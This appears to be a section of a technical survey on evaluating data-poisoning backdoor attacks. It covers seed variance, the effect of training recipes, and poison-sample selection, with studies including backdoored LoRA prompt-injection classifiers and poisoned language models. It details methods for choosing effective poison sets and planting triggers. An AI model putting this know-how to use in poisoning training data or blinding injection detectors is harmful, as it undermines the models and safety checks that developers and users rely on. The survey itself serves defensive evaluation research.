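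Lachnit and Karame found a delayed effect of this kind in federated learning. Raising the honest participants' weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001 lowered the highest ASR during the attack by 1.8 to 14.5 points, depending on the attack. It had a much larger effect on how long the backdoor lasted afterwards, reducing the longest time the ASR stayed above 50% by 62% to 100%.

The ranges also included recipes that nobody would deploy, such as training with very noisy labels. The optimizer's share of 0.36 may mostly reflect how badly some optimizers do at extreme learning rates. Watanabe, Bansal and Hutter (2023) point out in *PED-ANOVA* that the original functional ANOVA can't measure importance among only the best-performing recipes, and they offer a version that can. *Conditional PED-ANOVA* (2026) extends the idea to settings that exist only when another setting has a certain value. An auditor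 needs to know which settings change the ASR among recipes a victim might choose, and the CIFAR-10 table doesn't show this.

### How far to trust the CIFAR-10 result

Ten epochs is short for CIFAR-10. The base recipe reached 89.3% accuracy, well below the 95.0% that Schwarzschild and colleagues got from ResNet-18 in 200 epochs. At the base resistance point, the network trained on three altered images ten times each, for 30 exposures, whereas 200 epochs would give 600. With that much more exposure, both resistance points might be lower and the gap between them might shrink, much as Granziol's penalty lost most of its protection with longer training. Retraining with both recipes for 200 epochs would show whether this happens.

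A threshold of three images is also very sensitive to chance. The improvement would have been eightfold if the base resistance point had been two images, and fourfold if it had been four. If the 27 poison rates in the audit were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, only about six of the models had between one and five altered images. The midpoint could move if one of those models learned the backdoor by luck.

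The published numbers show signs of this kind of noise. In their comparison of larger gains, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov list a recipe with 87.2% clean accuracy and a resistance point of 0.58% for the single-pixel backdoor, both close to the values for the recipe in their main comparison. But the listed recipe's resistance point for the test backdoor is 0.015%, less than half the 0.032% in the main comparison. Even if the two recipes are the same, the improvement for the test backdoor could therefore be anywhere from about 2.5-fold to fivefold.

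The result may also depend on the trigger, because a single fixed seed generated its random pattern and some patterns may be easier to learn than others. Repeating the audits with new patterns, altered images and training seeds would show how stable the result is.

The single-pixel result is more convincing than the headline figure. Its resistance point rose from 97 images to 294, and one or two lucky images can't explain a difference that large. A threefold improvement is probably the safer estimate of what the search achieved on CIFAR-10, at least for short training.

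### Using the method to audit a paper

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov search for recipes that resist attacks. A reader who suspects that a published attack had a favourable recipe can use the same tools to find out how typical that recipe is. The steps are:

1. Keep the paper's poisoned dataset and list the settings that the victim would choose, with a plausible range for each.
2. Draw recipes at random from those ranges and train a model with each. A program that hunts for low ASR would try too many resistant recipes and distort the comparison.
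3. Keep the recipes whose clean accuracy is within, say, one point of the paper's recipe.
4. Report the median and range of their ASRs, and where the paper's own result falls among them.

Suppose 24 of 100 random recipes pass the accuracy test. Their ASRs range from 8% to 97%, with a median of 40%, and the paper's recipe gives 95%, which is higher than 22 of them. So the attack reaches 95% with the published recipe but typically 40% with others that are equally accurate. This doesn't prove that the authors picked the recipe to help the attack, because a recipe chosen at random from all 25 would rank in the top three 12% of the time.

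The evaluator should use the published recipe's accuracy in the accuracy test only if that recipe is a good one. Otherwise, the evaluator should look at recipes about as accurate as the standard one. The evaluator should also run each recipe with several seeds, or lucky and unlucky runs will make the spread across recipes look wider than it is.

The whole range matters if the attacker only supplies data. If the attacker trains and publishes the model, the maximum is the relevant number.

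Syros and colleagues came close to this kind of audit in 2025. They kept only recipes with at least 80% clean accuracy and listed ten with an ASR above 85%. The highest ASR, 96.5%, came with 85.1% clean accuracy, while the most accurate recipe on the list, at 89.0%, had an ASR of 86.6%. The list is useful for testing defences, but it can't show the full spread because it leaves out recipes with lower ASRs. The 80% limit is also low, given that some recipes reach 89%.

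They count an attack as successful only if its ASR stays above a chosen level in every training round with acceptable clean accuracy, so it can't qualify just because training happened to stop at a good moment.

Lachnit and Karame provide the clearest example of two equally accurate recipes with different attack results. With the settings from the original papers, A3FL had an average ASR of 95.0% against FoolsGold, and clean accuracy was 85.4%. They then searched 24 combinations of the honest participants' settings. With the combination they recommend, clean accuracy was 85.5%, but the ASR was 72.8%, even though the attacker had retuned all its settings in response. For another attack, Chameleon, the ASR fell from 72.3% to 12.3% without any defence, but this result doesn't meet the equal-accuracy test because clean accuracy also fell, from 88.9% to 84.7%.

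Lachnit and Karame also reviewed 15 papers on federated backdoor attacks and found that the attackers' settings varied more than the honest participants'. Attackers trained for 1 to 15 local epochs, while honest participants nearly always trained for 2. In their own tests, raising the honest participants' local epochs to 20 lowered the highest ASR of each of the four attacks by 13 to 62 points. For three of the attacks, clean accuracy changed by less than 3 points.

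## Repeating the attack with different random seeds

Two models trained with the same recipe and the same altered examples but different random seeds can have very different ASRs. Retraining with several seeds shows how much of a result comes from chance. It also helps evaluators compare recipes, because a 20-point difference in ASR between two learning rates means little if two runs at the same learning rate can differ by 30 points.

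### What a seed controls

A training run involves several kinds of random choice. The last column shows who controls each one if the attacker supplies only data.

| Source of randomness | What it changes | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Where training starts | Victim |
| Data order | Which examples share a batch and which come last | Victim |
| Augmentation | How each image is cropped or flipped | Victim |
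| Dropout | Which parts of the network are switched off at each step | Victim |
| Choice of poisoned examples | Which examples carry the trigger | Attacker |
| Trigger placement | Where the trigger goes, if its position varies | Attacker |

One seed can set all the random choices in a run, or each choice can have its own seed. *Poisoning the Genome* (2026) plants backdoors in models of DNA sequences. For one model, one seed sets the initial weights, the data order and the dropout, and a second determines the poisoned documents and the training steps at which they appear. All runs share these two seeds, so clean and poisoned runs train on the same data except where poison replaces it. This makes the runs easy to compare, but it doesn't show how much the result would vary with other seeds.

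Two training runs with the same seed can still produce different models, because computers round numbers and the result of a long sum therefore depends on the order of the additions. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split sums into parts that may finish in a different order each time. The resulting errors are tiny, but thousands of training steps can amplify them into noticeably different weights. Software settings can force a fixed order, though this usually slows training, and a different processor or software version may still change the result. Training twice with the same seed shows how much variation remains.

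### A jump that turned out to be a slope

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Travis Lelle trained adapters that turn Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model, into a classifier that detects prompt injections, which are texts written to override another model's instructions. To plant the backdoor, Lelle copied some of the injections in the training data, put a reference to an internet standard in front of each copy and labelled the copies benign. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of 60 test injections that the classifier misses when they start with that reference.

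The clean training set had 546 examples. Training took 200 steps of 16 examples each, so with 25 altered examples added, the model saw each example five or six times.

Lelle first trained one adapter at each of six poison counts. The ASR was 1.7% or lower with 0, 3, 5 and 10 altered examples, and 100% with 25 and 50. The jump between 10 and 25 could be a sharp transition or a gradual one with a lot of variation between seeds, and Lelle points out that single runs at such widely spaced counts can't show which. Lelle then trained 30 more adapters, with three seeds at every count from 15 to 24.

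| Altered examples | Mean ASR (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.1 | 8.6 |
| 16 | 30.6 | 6.8 |
| 17 | 39.4 | 7.9 |
| 18 | 45.6 | 13.9 |
| 19 | 56.1 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 72.8 | 17.1 |
| 21 | 78.9 | 15.5 |
| 22 | 68.9 | 21.7 |
| 23 | 91.7 | 2.4 |
| 24 | 93.9 | 6.4 |

The mean ASR rose gradually between 15 and 23 altered examples, by about 7.6 points per example. The dip at 22 probably doesn't mean that 22 altered examples work worse than 21, because the three runs at each of these counts varied so much.

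The standard deviation peaked at 21.7 points with 22 altered examples and fell to 2.4 with 23, where the best and worst runs differed by only three test prompts. Some of that drop is probably luck, because three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. At 19, in the middle of the rise, the standard deviation was only 5.5 points, well below its value at 18 or 20. The broad pattern is more reliable, with the standard deviation averaging about 15 points from 18 to 22 altered examples and about 4 points at 23 and 24. Average clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% at all ten counts, so it did not indicate how well the backdoor worked.

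### Other models, adapter sizes and triggers

Lelle repeated the attack on a larger Qwen model and on Llama 3.2 1B, a model from a different family. Two further experiments on the 1.5B model varied the trigger and the adapter's rank, which limits how complex a change the adapter can make. The main experiments used rank 16. Each row below summarises three runs.

| Model and change | Altered examples | Mean ASR (%) | Lowest to highest (%) |
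|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 3 | 6.1 | 1.7 to 11.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 5 | 25.6 | 3.3 to 58.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 7 | 66.1 | 58.3 to 78.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 10 | 85.0 | 75.0 to 98.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 15 | 96.1 | 91.7 to 100 |
| Llama 1B | 25 | 70.6 | 26.7 to 96.7 |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 8 | 25 | 52.8 | 51.7 to 55.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 32 | 25 | 100 | 100 to 100 |
| Qwen 1.5B, second trigger | 25 | 79.4 | 66.7 to 90.0 |

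Lelle's list of main findings gives an ASR of 58% for the 7B model with five altered examples, which is the best of three runs. The worst run reached 3.3%. The attacker in this threat model trains and publishes the adapter, so they could pick the best seed. That makes 58% a fair estimate of what three attempts can achieve, but a poor basis for comparing models. The conclusion that the larger model needs fewer altered examples still holds, because with 15 altered examples and three seeds each, the mean ASR was 96.1% for the 7B model and 31.1% for the 1.5B model.

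Someone who repeated the attack on Llama with seed 1 alone would have got an ASR of 30% or less and might have concluded that the attack doesn't work on that model. With seed 2, they would have got 88% or more. One success or failure on a new model is therefore weak evidence of whether an attack works.

Testing the same Llama adapters twice also gave different results. Lelle describes the differences as one to three test prompts, but the two values for seed 42 are 71.7% and 90.0%, a gap of 11 prompts out of 60. The evaluation always takes the model's most likely output, so random sampling can't explain this gap, which is almost as large as the highest standard deviation between seeds in the main experiment. Evaluators should test at least one model twice before they attribute differences between seeds to training.

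In the rank comparison, Lelle lists a mean of 100% for rank 16 with 25 altered examples, but that value comes from the single run in the first sweep. Three runs with 24 altered examples averaged 93.9%, so the true mean at 25 may be slightly below 100%. It would still be far above the 52.8% for rank 8.

The second trigger was a longer phrase of mostly common English words that claims an administrator's approval. It was less reliable than the first with 25 altered examples, so the number of altered examples that is enough for one trigger may not be enough for another on the same model.

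### One seed with several effects

Lelle attributes the spread between 18 and 22 altered examples to the choice of examples, writing that some draws of 22 injections produce an effective backdoor and others don't. The experiments can't establish this, because the seed that determined the choice of examples also set the initial weights and the data order. Changing it therefore changed both D and s in ASR(D, r, s), and differences in the initial weights or data order could have caused the same spread.

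Elsewhere, Lelle attributes variation between seeds to the initial weights, which the same seed also sets. One measure of how much training changed the weights of the 7B adapters varied more between seeds than between poison counts. The evidence is better in this case, because adapters trained without any altered examples varied almost as much as the poisoned ones. The choice of altered examples can't explain differences between adapters that had none, but the data order still could.

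The cause of the variation between seeds matters most when the attacker supplies only data. If results vary because of which examples are poisoned, the attacker can test several sets on their own models and submit the best one. But if the initial weights or the data order cause the variation, the result depends on the victim's seed, and the attacker can only add more poisoned examples, which may not work. Distinguishing these cases requires experiments that vary only the poisoned examples.

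*PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of poisoning attacks on instruction-following language models, comes closer to this by varying what it calls a data seed. It tests 48 combinations of model and attack, each with three seeds. The median standard error was 5.1 points, or a standard deviation of about 9 points between runs (5.1 × √3). In the most variable case, the ASR was 63.7% with a spread of 16.2 points. *PoisonForge* attributes such cases to the wording of the few poisoned examples, which is plausible if the data seed changed nothing else. The overall ranking of the attacks was the same with every seed, so a single seed would have given a good idea of which attacks were stronger, but not always of how strong they were.

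### Why results vary most in the transition zone

Suppose each seed shifts the success curve slightly to the left or right, so that one run needs 18 altered examples to reach a certain ASR and another needs 22. At a fixed poison count, the effect on the ASR is roughly

spread in ASR ≈ slope of the curve × spread in the shift.

In Lelle's main experiment, the slope was about 7.6 points per example and the spread in the transition zone was about 15 points, so the seeds shifted the curve by about two examples. With 50 altered examples the curve is flat, so a shift of two examples has no visible effect on the ASR, even though training is just as random as before.

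The limits of the scale also reduce the spread. If the mean ASR is m, written as a fraction, the standard deviation between runs can't exceed

√(m(1 − m)).

For a given mean success rate, the standard deviation across runs reaches its maximum only if every run succeeds completely or fails completely. That maximum is 50 points for a mean of 50%, 22 points for a mean of 95% and 10 points for a mean of 99%. Runs that average close to 100% must therefore have similar success rates, while runs that average near 50% may or may not. The three rank-8 adapters averaged 52.8% and differed by only two test prompts. This similarity may be due to chance, or the low rank may keep every run near that level.

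A saturated attack is usually stable across seeds, but a single high result doesn't prove that an attack is saturated. With 10 altered examples, one of the 7B adapters had an ASR of 98.3% and another had 75.0%. Anyone who trained only the first would have thought the attack was nearly perfect.

One check, which takes only one more training run, is to train a model with half as many altered examples. If its ASR is also close to 100%, the original count is probably well above the transition zone. Here the check would have used five altered examples, and none of the three adapters trained with five had an ASR above 58.3%. Lelle also trained single 7B adapters with 20, 25, 35 and 50 altered examples, and all four reached at least 98.3%. Together, these four results are good evidence of saturation, although each count has only one run.

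Two attacks can be at different points on their curves at the same poison rate, which may be why WaNet's ASR varied much more between seeds than the patch attack's when Tajalli and colleagues altered 5% of the images. In their low-rate tests on CIFAR-10, they altered 2% of the images for WaNet instead of 0.3%, because models have difficulty learning its faint warping from so few examples. Even 5% may therefore be inside WaNet's transition zone. They didn't repeat the low-rate runs with other seeds, so those results could be less stable. Changing the target class moved the ASR of both attacks by less than one point.

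### Seeds in language model training

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with three seeds for each of 24 combinations of model size, amount of data and poison count. The backdoor makes the model produce gibberish after the trigger. They measured its effect by the rise in perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 for models of every size, but with 100 documents the attack didn't work.

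This is strong evidence that 250 documents are enough for this attack, and the plots include the lowest and highest result for each combination. But Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 250 documents, where results would probably vary most between seeds. The similar results across seeds at 250 and 500 documents don't show that the attack would be equally predictable at 150.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German after a trigger. With 1,000 training examples, they did two runs at most poison counts, but three at 30, 40, 50 and 60 because results varied more there. With 100,000 examples, cost limited them to one run at most counts and two at 40, 50 and 60.

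Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that include a trigger, with five runs per setting, and highlighted the median. A median isn't sensitive to one odd run, but it can hide failures. If three runs reach 95% attack success and two reach 5%, the median is 95%. They avoided this problem by plotting the individual runs as well.

The learning rate can shift the transition zone substantially. With GPT-3.5-turbo, reducing the learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for an ASR above 80% from 20 to 90. Fifty poisoned examples would therefore be enough at a multiplier of 16 but too few at 1. An evaluator who changes the training settings can't assume that the spread between seeds stays the same, and should rerun the seeds under the new settings.

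A higher learning rate may also make results noisier. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, from three points in its original training. They trained only on poisoned batches, with three seeds from each point. The model needed about as many batches to learn the backdoor at the original learning rates as at a fixed low rate, but results varied more from the earliest point, where the original rate was higher.

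### How much the data order can matter

Souly and colleagues also tested extreme orderings of the training data with Llama. Mixing the poisoned examples evenly into the training data worked best. Putting them all at the end worked about as well with 100 or more poisoned examples, but failed with 20. Putting them at the end was much less successful when the learning rate fell steadily during training, because the last updates were very small.

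An ordinary shuffle rarely produces an order this extreme. The chance that 20 poisoned examples all land in the second half of the data is about one in a million (0.5²⁰), but for three examples it is one in eight. The data order should therefore matter most when there are few poisoned examples and the model sees each one only once. Over many epochs, each example appears in a new position every time, so the differences partly average out.

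In the Pythia experiments, the model also needed more poisoned examples in total when they made up a larger share of each poisoned batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of updates on poisoned data, and packing the examples into fewer batches gives it fewer updates. The effect appeared only with many poisoned examples per batch, which a real attacker is unlikely to achieve.

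### Contrastive models

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked models like CLIP, which learn to match images with their captions. Their simplest attack uses no trigger. The attacker adds copies of one target image with false captions, so that the model puts that image in the wrong class. Across 32 trained models, the attack succeeded about 40% of the time with three such copies among three million captioned images. If they had trained only one model, the attack would most likely have failed, and three copies would have seemed too few. The mixed results may also have causes other than the random seed, because the experiments used random target images and classes.

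Their backdoor attack uses a small patch as the trigger. With 300 poisoned images, or 0.01% of the data, the attack success rate was 50%. They trained 32 models at each of three poison rates. Each model took roughly 100 hours of processor time, for a total of almost 10,000 hours.

To save computing time, they used eight models per setting in later experiments and a less noisy measure, the backdoor z-score. It compares how similar the model finds two images with the patch and how similar it finds two ordinary images. (Their printed formula divides the difference by the variance, but their worked example makes sense only with the standard deviation.)

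The z-scores showed that model size has its own transition zone. The attack never worked on a model with one million parameters. With five million parameters, the z-score was 5.4 in some runs and 0.3 in others. With 30 million, it was always between 5.1 and 5.9. A less noisy measure can't remove this variation, because some of the five-million-parameter models learned the backdoor and others didn't. Researchers who test an attack on a small model to save money may therefore need more seeds than for a large one, which cancels part of the saving.

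Some authors run more seeds. *Dark Distillation* (2025), whose attack plants backdoors in small synthetic datasets made to replace larger ones, reports means and standard deviations across ten seeds.

### When more poison weakens the attack

The advice to look for saturation at high poison counts assumes that more poison makes an attack stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found an exception. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 30,000 lists, some of them these and the rest produced by the ordinary model for other users. They measured how often the fine-tuned copy answered unrelated questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael.

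The rate of German answers was 0% with no poisoned lists, 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and 0% when all of them were. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a model needs clean examples without the trigger to learn to associate the behaviour with the trigger rather than with the whole task. Adding 100,000 clean lists to 5,000 poisoned ones raised the rate from 0% to 72.0%. Extra training doesn't explain the increase, because a model trained only on the 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German, even with as many training steps as the largest mixture.

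They trained three models at each poison rate. When they repeated the experiment, the attack's success again rose and then fell as the poison rate increased, but the height and position of the peak varied. Results can differ between seeds on both the rising and falling slopes. A poison rate far above the rising slope may be on the falling one, or past it, where the attack fails with every seed. If an attack fails at a high poison rate, evaluators should also try lower rates, with several seeds at each, before they conclude that it doesn't work.

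## Testing how much the choice of poisoned samples matters

When one seed determines both which examples are poisoned and the randomness in the victim model's training, as in Lelle's adapter study, an evaluator can't tell from the results which of them made the ASR vary. The evaluator can find out by varying the two separately.

### A crossed design

A poison set is the group of examples that an attacker alters. In a crossed design, the evaluator draws several poison sets and trains a model on each set with each of several victim seeds. The trigger, the poison count and the recipe stay the same. The victim seed must not influence which examples carry the trigger. The altered examples should also replace their originals, so that a given seed produces the same data order in every run.

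The table below shows invented results for four poison sets and three seeds. The values are ASRs in per cent.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 80 | 62 | 68 | 70 |
| Set B | 58 | 60 | 56 | 58 |
| Set C | 66 | 50 | 40 | 52 |
| Set D | 40 | 48 | 32 | 40 |
| Average | 61 | 55 | 49 | 55 |

An evaluator who used only seed 1 would rank set C above set B, although B has the higher average. To split the variance, the evaluator first calculates how far each run is from what its set and seed would predict:

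remainder = run − set average − seed average + overall average.

For set A with seed 1, the remainder is 80 − 70 − 61 + 55 = 4. The squares of the twelve remainders add up to 360. Dividing that sum by (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 gives a remainder variance of 60.

The variance of the four set averages is 156. Noise contributes 60/3 = 20 of this, because averaging three runs per set doesn't fully cancel the remainders. That leaves 136 for the poison sets. The variance of the three seed averages is 36, of which noise contributes 60/4 = 15, leaving 21 for the seeds. The total is 136 + 21 + 60 = 217, so the choice of poison set accounts for about 63% of the variance.

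The remainder includes both interactions between the poison set and the seed and differences between runs with identical seeds. Repeating a few runs exactly would separate these two sources. An attacker who supplies only data controls neither the seed nor the remainder. Seed and remainder have a combined variance of 81, so the ASR would have a standard deviation of about 9 points across retraining runs on the same poison set. The choice of set contributes a standard deviation of about 12 points.

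Four sets of poisoned samples give only a rough estimate of how much the choice of samples matters. With enough computing time for 24 runs, eight sets with three seeds each would usually give a better estimate than four sets with six seeds each.

### Random sets can look alike when selected sets don't

A crossed design that uses only random sets measures how much chance differences between the sets matter, but not how much an attacker could gain by choosing images carefully. Suppose a third of all candidate images are good for teaching the model the trigger. In random sets of 750 images, the share of good ones has a standard deviation of only 1.7 percentage points, so the sets are nearly equivalent. In random sets of 22, the standard deviation is 10 points. An attacker who can recognise the good images can choose 750 of them, a set that a random draw would almost never produce.

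*Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports that, in three backdoor settings with the language model LLaMA-3-8B, poison sets from the same pool of candidates gave ASRs from 3% to 80%, with the model, clean data, trigger, target behaviour and poison count all fixed. Random variation between training runs can widen a range like this unless every set is trained with several seeds. But a search method designed to find strong sets raised the ASR by 30 points on average over the best methods that estimate each example's influence, and random variation alone is unlikely to explain that gain.

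### Which altered images do the work

Xia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, looked for the useful altered images by counting how often a network forgot each one. A network forgets an altered image when it gives the image the attacker's label at one training step and a different label at the next. They trained VGG-16, an older type of image network, on CIFAR-10 with a faint picture blended over the altered images. The network never forgot 66.1% of the altered images, forgot 17.0% once and forgot the rest at least twice.

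They then removed altered images and measured the ASR again. Removing images at random weakened the attack from the start. When they removed the least-forgotten images first, the ASR barely changed until 40% were gone, fell between 40% and 60%, and fell rapidly after that. The network had never forgotten any of the first 60% removed, so never-forgotten images do contribute to the attack, but many of them are redundant.

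Later work found a similar share of forgotten images. In *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks*, an extended version of the same research, Li, Xia and colleagues (2023) used VGG-13 and averaged five runs. About 38% of the altered images were forgotten at least once, compared with 33.9% in the original experiment.

Xia and colleagues based a search method called FUS on this observation. It starts with a random poison set. Each round trains a network, discards the half of the set with the fewest forgetting events, and refills the set at random. After ten rounds, the selected sets reached the same ASR on CIFAR-10 as random sets while containing only 47% to 75% as many images.

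The curves behind those percentages compare the best of 3 selected runs with the best of 30 random runs. Each search trains ten networks, so the two methods use about the same computing time. The best of 30 runs benefits more from luck than the best of 3, which favours random selection. Because both curves show only the best runs, they don't show what an attacker should expect when a victim trains once. In a separate test with ten random runs, the average ASR was 95.4% and the best was 96.3%.

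In another experiment, Xia and colleagues varied the share of the set that each round discards. Discarding all of it makes the final set a new random sample. With 750 altered images added to the 50,000 clean ones, the ASR was 96.6% when each round discarded half the set and 93.2% when it discarded everything. Interpolating between their values suggests that a random set would need about 1,600 images to reach 96.6%. The same improvement can be described as 3.4 points of ASR or as a saving of more than half the images. The saving looks larger because ASR rises very slowly with the number of altered images at this point, so readers need both numbers.

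The search favoured classes that resemble the target, such as automobiles when the target was "truck". But random sets with the same mix of classes did no better than ordinary random sets, so the advantage came from the particular images. Li, Xia and colleagues add that this advantage depends on how an image interacts with the trigger, so an attacker who changes the trigger may need to select new images.

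### Why two versions of a benchmark reach different conclusions

BackdoorBench is a large collection of attacks and defences that researchers can run under common settings. In the January 2024 version of *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) concluded that choosing which samples to poison at random is the best strategy in most cases. In the July 2024 version, Wu and colleagues concluded that the choice of samples is an important factor, especially at low poison rates.

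Both versions describe the same experiment. It covers four attacks on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs, with 1% or 10% of the images altered. It compares random selection with three strategies based on a network trained on clean data:

- **Least confidence** picks the images whose correct label the network is least sure of.
- **Maximum entropy** picks the images for which the network spreads its confidence most evenly over the classes.
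- **Minimum margin** picks the images with the smallest gap between the two most likely classes.

At a 1% poison rate, random selection and minimum margin generally beat the other two strategies. At 10%, most strategies performed about the same. The choice of images can therefore matter at 1%, mainly because some strategies did worse than random selection. At 10%, the attacker alters 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, which is probably enough to make up for a poor choice.

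Neither result contradicts Xia and colleagues, because the benchmark didn't test FUS or any other method that takes the trigger into account. According to the January version, it is hard to judge a sample's effect without considering the trigger.

Picking only the highest-scoring images can also give a set with too little variety. In *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) scored CIFAR-10 images by how little the trigger changed their features. Poisoning the 500 highest-scoring images worked less well than poisoning 500 random ones, but poisoning a random 500 of the top 5,000 worked better than either. Too little variety may also be why least confidence and maximum entropy did badly in BackdoorBench.

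*Diversity Matters* (2026) supports this explanation. Its method sorts the images into as many groups as there are images to poison, then takes one typical image from each group. In all six combinations of dataset and attack, it had the highest average ASR of seven selection methods, beating the strongest rival by 4.6 points on average. The July version of BackdoorBench described finding a better and more stable strategy than random selection as an open problem, and there has clearly been progress since.

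### Selected sets and unfamiliar victims

The attacker usually has to select images with a stand-in network, since the victim's network doesn't exist yet. Xia and colleagues tested their selected sets on other architectures, optimizers, batch sizes and learning rates. The sets still beat random ones, by 1 to 6 points on CIFAR-10.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) retested FUS in *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy* and found smaller gains. They selected images with ResNet-18 and trained ResNet-34 as the victim. They replaced fewer than 1% of the CIFAR-10 images with altered versions, whereas Xia and colleagues had added altered copies to the full training set. The table compares random selection, FUS and LPS, the method Zhu, Zhang and colleagues propose, which searches for images that are hard for the stand-in network to learn with the trigger. Values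 are average ASRs in per cent, with standard deviations over three trials.

| Attack | Altered images | Random | FUS | LPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, one target class | 108 | 62.6 ± 5.2 | 64.7 ± 5.9 | 76.4 ± 5.0 |
| Patch, one target class | 432 | 89.2 ± 1.1 | 90.1 ± 0.3 | 91.6 ± 1.3 |
| Patch, each class relabelled as the next | 108 | 0.9 ± 0.2 | 1.0 ± 0.1 | 36.6 ± 2.7 |
| Blended picture, one target class | 216 | 75.7 ± 1.5 | 80.5 ± 1.2 | 87.2 ± 0.8 |
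| Wave pattern, clean-label | 216 | 18.7 ± 3.2 | 28.5 ± 1.1 | 51.3 ± 4.2 |

With 108 patched images and one target class, FUS gained 2 points over random selection, well within the spread between trials. Its gains with the blended picture and the wave pattern are more convincing. LPS gained much more, especially in the transition zone. With only 27 patched images, far below that zone, the ASR stayed under 1% with every selection method.

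Li, Sun and colleagues tested what happens when the stand-in and the victim differ. They ran FUS with one training setup and trained victims with a different augmentation, optimizer or architecture. For comparison, they also ran FUS with each victim's own setup. The samples chosen this way generally gave a higher ASR, except when the two setups were already very similar.

One of their triggers is a faint pattern that differs from image to image. When the victim used the same recipe as the search, FUS raised this trigger's ASR from 74.1% to 82.8%. When the victim used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0005 instead, the ASR rose only from 79.5% to 81.9%. The gain fell from 8.7 points to 2.4, and the higher starting point explains only part of the drop. Changing the architecture from VGG-16 to ResNet-18 reduced the gain less, to 7.8 points.

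The mismatched sets beat random ones in every combination that Li, Sun and colleagues list for CIFAR-10, so the gains shrank but didn't disappear. One row looks like a copying error, because three selection methods have exactly the same ASRs on three different networks, but the pattern holds without it.

Their own method avoids the problem because it doesn't simulate the attack. As described above, it draws at random from the images whose features the trigger changes least, which requires only a network trained on clean data. It beat FUS in 63 of the 72 combinations of trigger, augmentation and architecture, so an attacker can gain from selection without guessing the victim's training setup. It was also faster. Selection on CIFAR-10 took 17 seconds with the clean network already trained, or about nine minutes including that training, compared with two and a half hours for FUS.

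### Selecting with data from only one class

Clean-label attacks may benefit most from selection, because the network can often recognise the altered images without using the trigger. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who supplies the images of one class, doesn't see the other classes and knows nothing about the victim's network or training. Such an attacker could target a face recognition company that asks each user for their own photos.

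Their main method uses a publicly available network to compute each image's features. It then picks the images that are least similar to their 50 nearest neighbours in the class. An unusual airplane is harder to recognise as an airplane, so the victim's network is more likely to rely on the trigger when learning to classify it.

The table shows ASRs in per cent when the attacker altered 250 CIFAR-10 images, or 5% of the target class. The public network had learned from unlabelled images.

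| Trigger | ResNet-18, random | ResNet-18, selected | VGG-19, random | VGG-19, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 30.8 | 86.2 | 63.2 | 81.4 |
| Blended picture | 28.9 | 44.6 | 17.3 | 30.7 |
| Wave pattern | 50.3 | 76.4 | 22.3 | 46.7 |

These comparisons come without standard deviations, but another of their experiments gives an idea of the spread. They repeated the wave-pattern attack on ResNet-18, letting the attacker choose from only 20% or 50% of the target class. This limit should not affect random selection, provided the available images were a random sample. The three results for random selection were 45.3%, 43.4% and 50.3%, a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, which is far smaller than the 26-point gain from selection. Selection with this public network also beat random selection in all 36 combinations of dataset, victim network, trigger and poison rate in the main experiments,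 which would be very unlikely if it had no effect.

A weak training recipe probably doesn't explain the results, because the attacked ResNet-18 reached about 94.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 95.0% that Schwarzschild and colleagues got from their standard recipe.

But the size of the gain varied widely. On the traffic signs, selection raised the patch attack's ASR on ResNet-18 only from 5.7% to 10.4%. An alternative method, which trains a stand-in network on unrelated images in many classes, sometimes did worse than random selection on this dataset, lowering the ASR from 24.9% to 16.6% with the blended picture and VGG-19. Nguyen and colleagues describe the improvements on this dataset as consistent, which is true of all their other methods but not of this one.

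They also trained vision transformers, a different family of networks, on images selected with a ResNet-50. The patch attack's ASR rose from 11.3% to 47.2% on CIFAR-10, but only from 6.7% to 7.5% on the traffic signs.

An evaluator who happens to poison typical images can badly underestimate an attack. With the Narcissus trigger and only 25 altered CIFAR-10 images, the average ASR over three attacks was 89.7% for unusual images, 56.2% for randomly chosen ones and 13.1% for typical ones.

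### When a selected set is fair

The attacker chooses which images to alter in all the usual threat models, so using a selected set does not in itself unfairly favour the attack. But the selection must use only what the attacker would have. A search with the victim's exact recipe is fair if the threat model assumes the attacker knows that recipe. Otherwise, a paper should report the result for victims whose recipes differ from the one used in the search. Nguyen and colleagues' attacker needs neither the recipe nor data from the other classes, so their selection is fair under much stricter limits on the attacker than FUS is.

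A high ASR may also be due to luck when researchers try several poison sets and report the run with the highest ASR. That run may have had a favorable seed as well as an effective poison set. To estimate how much the set contributed, researchers can keep the chosen set fixed and train new victim models with seeds that were not used to choose it.

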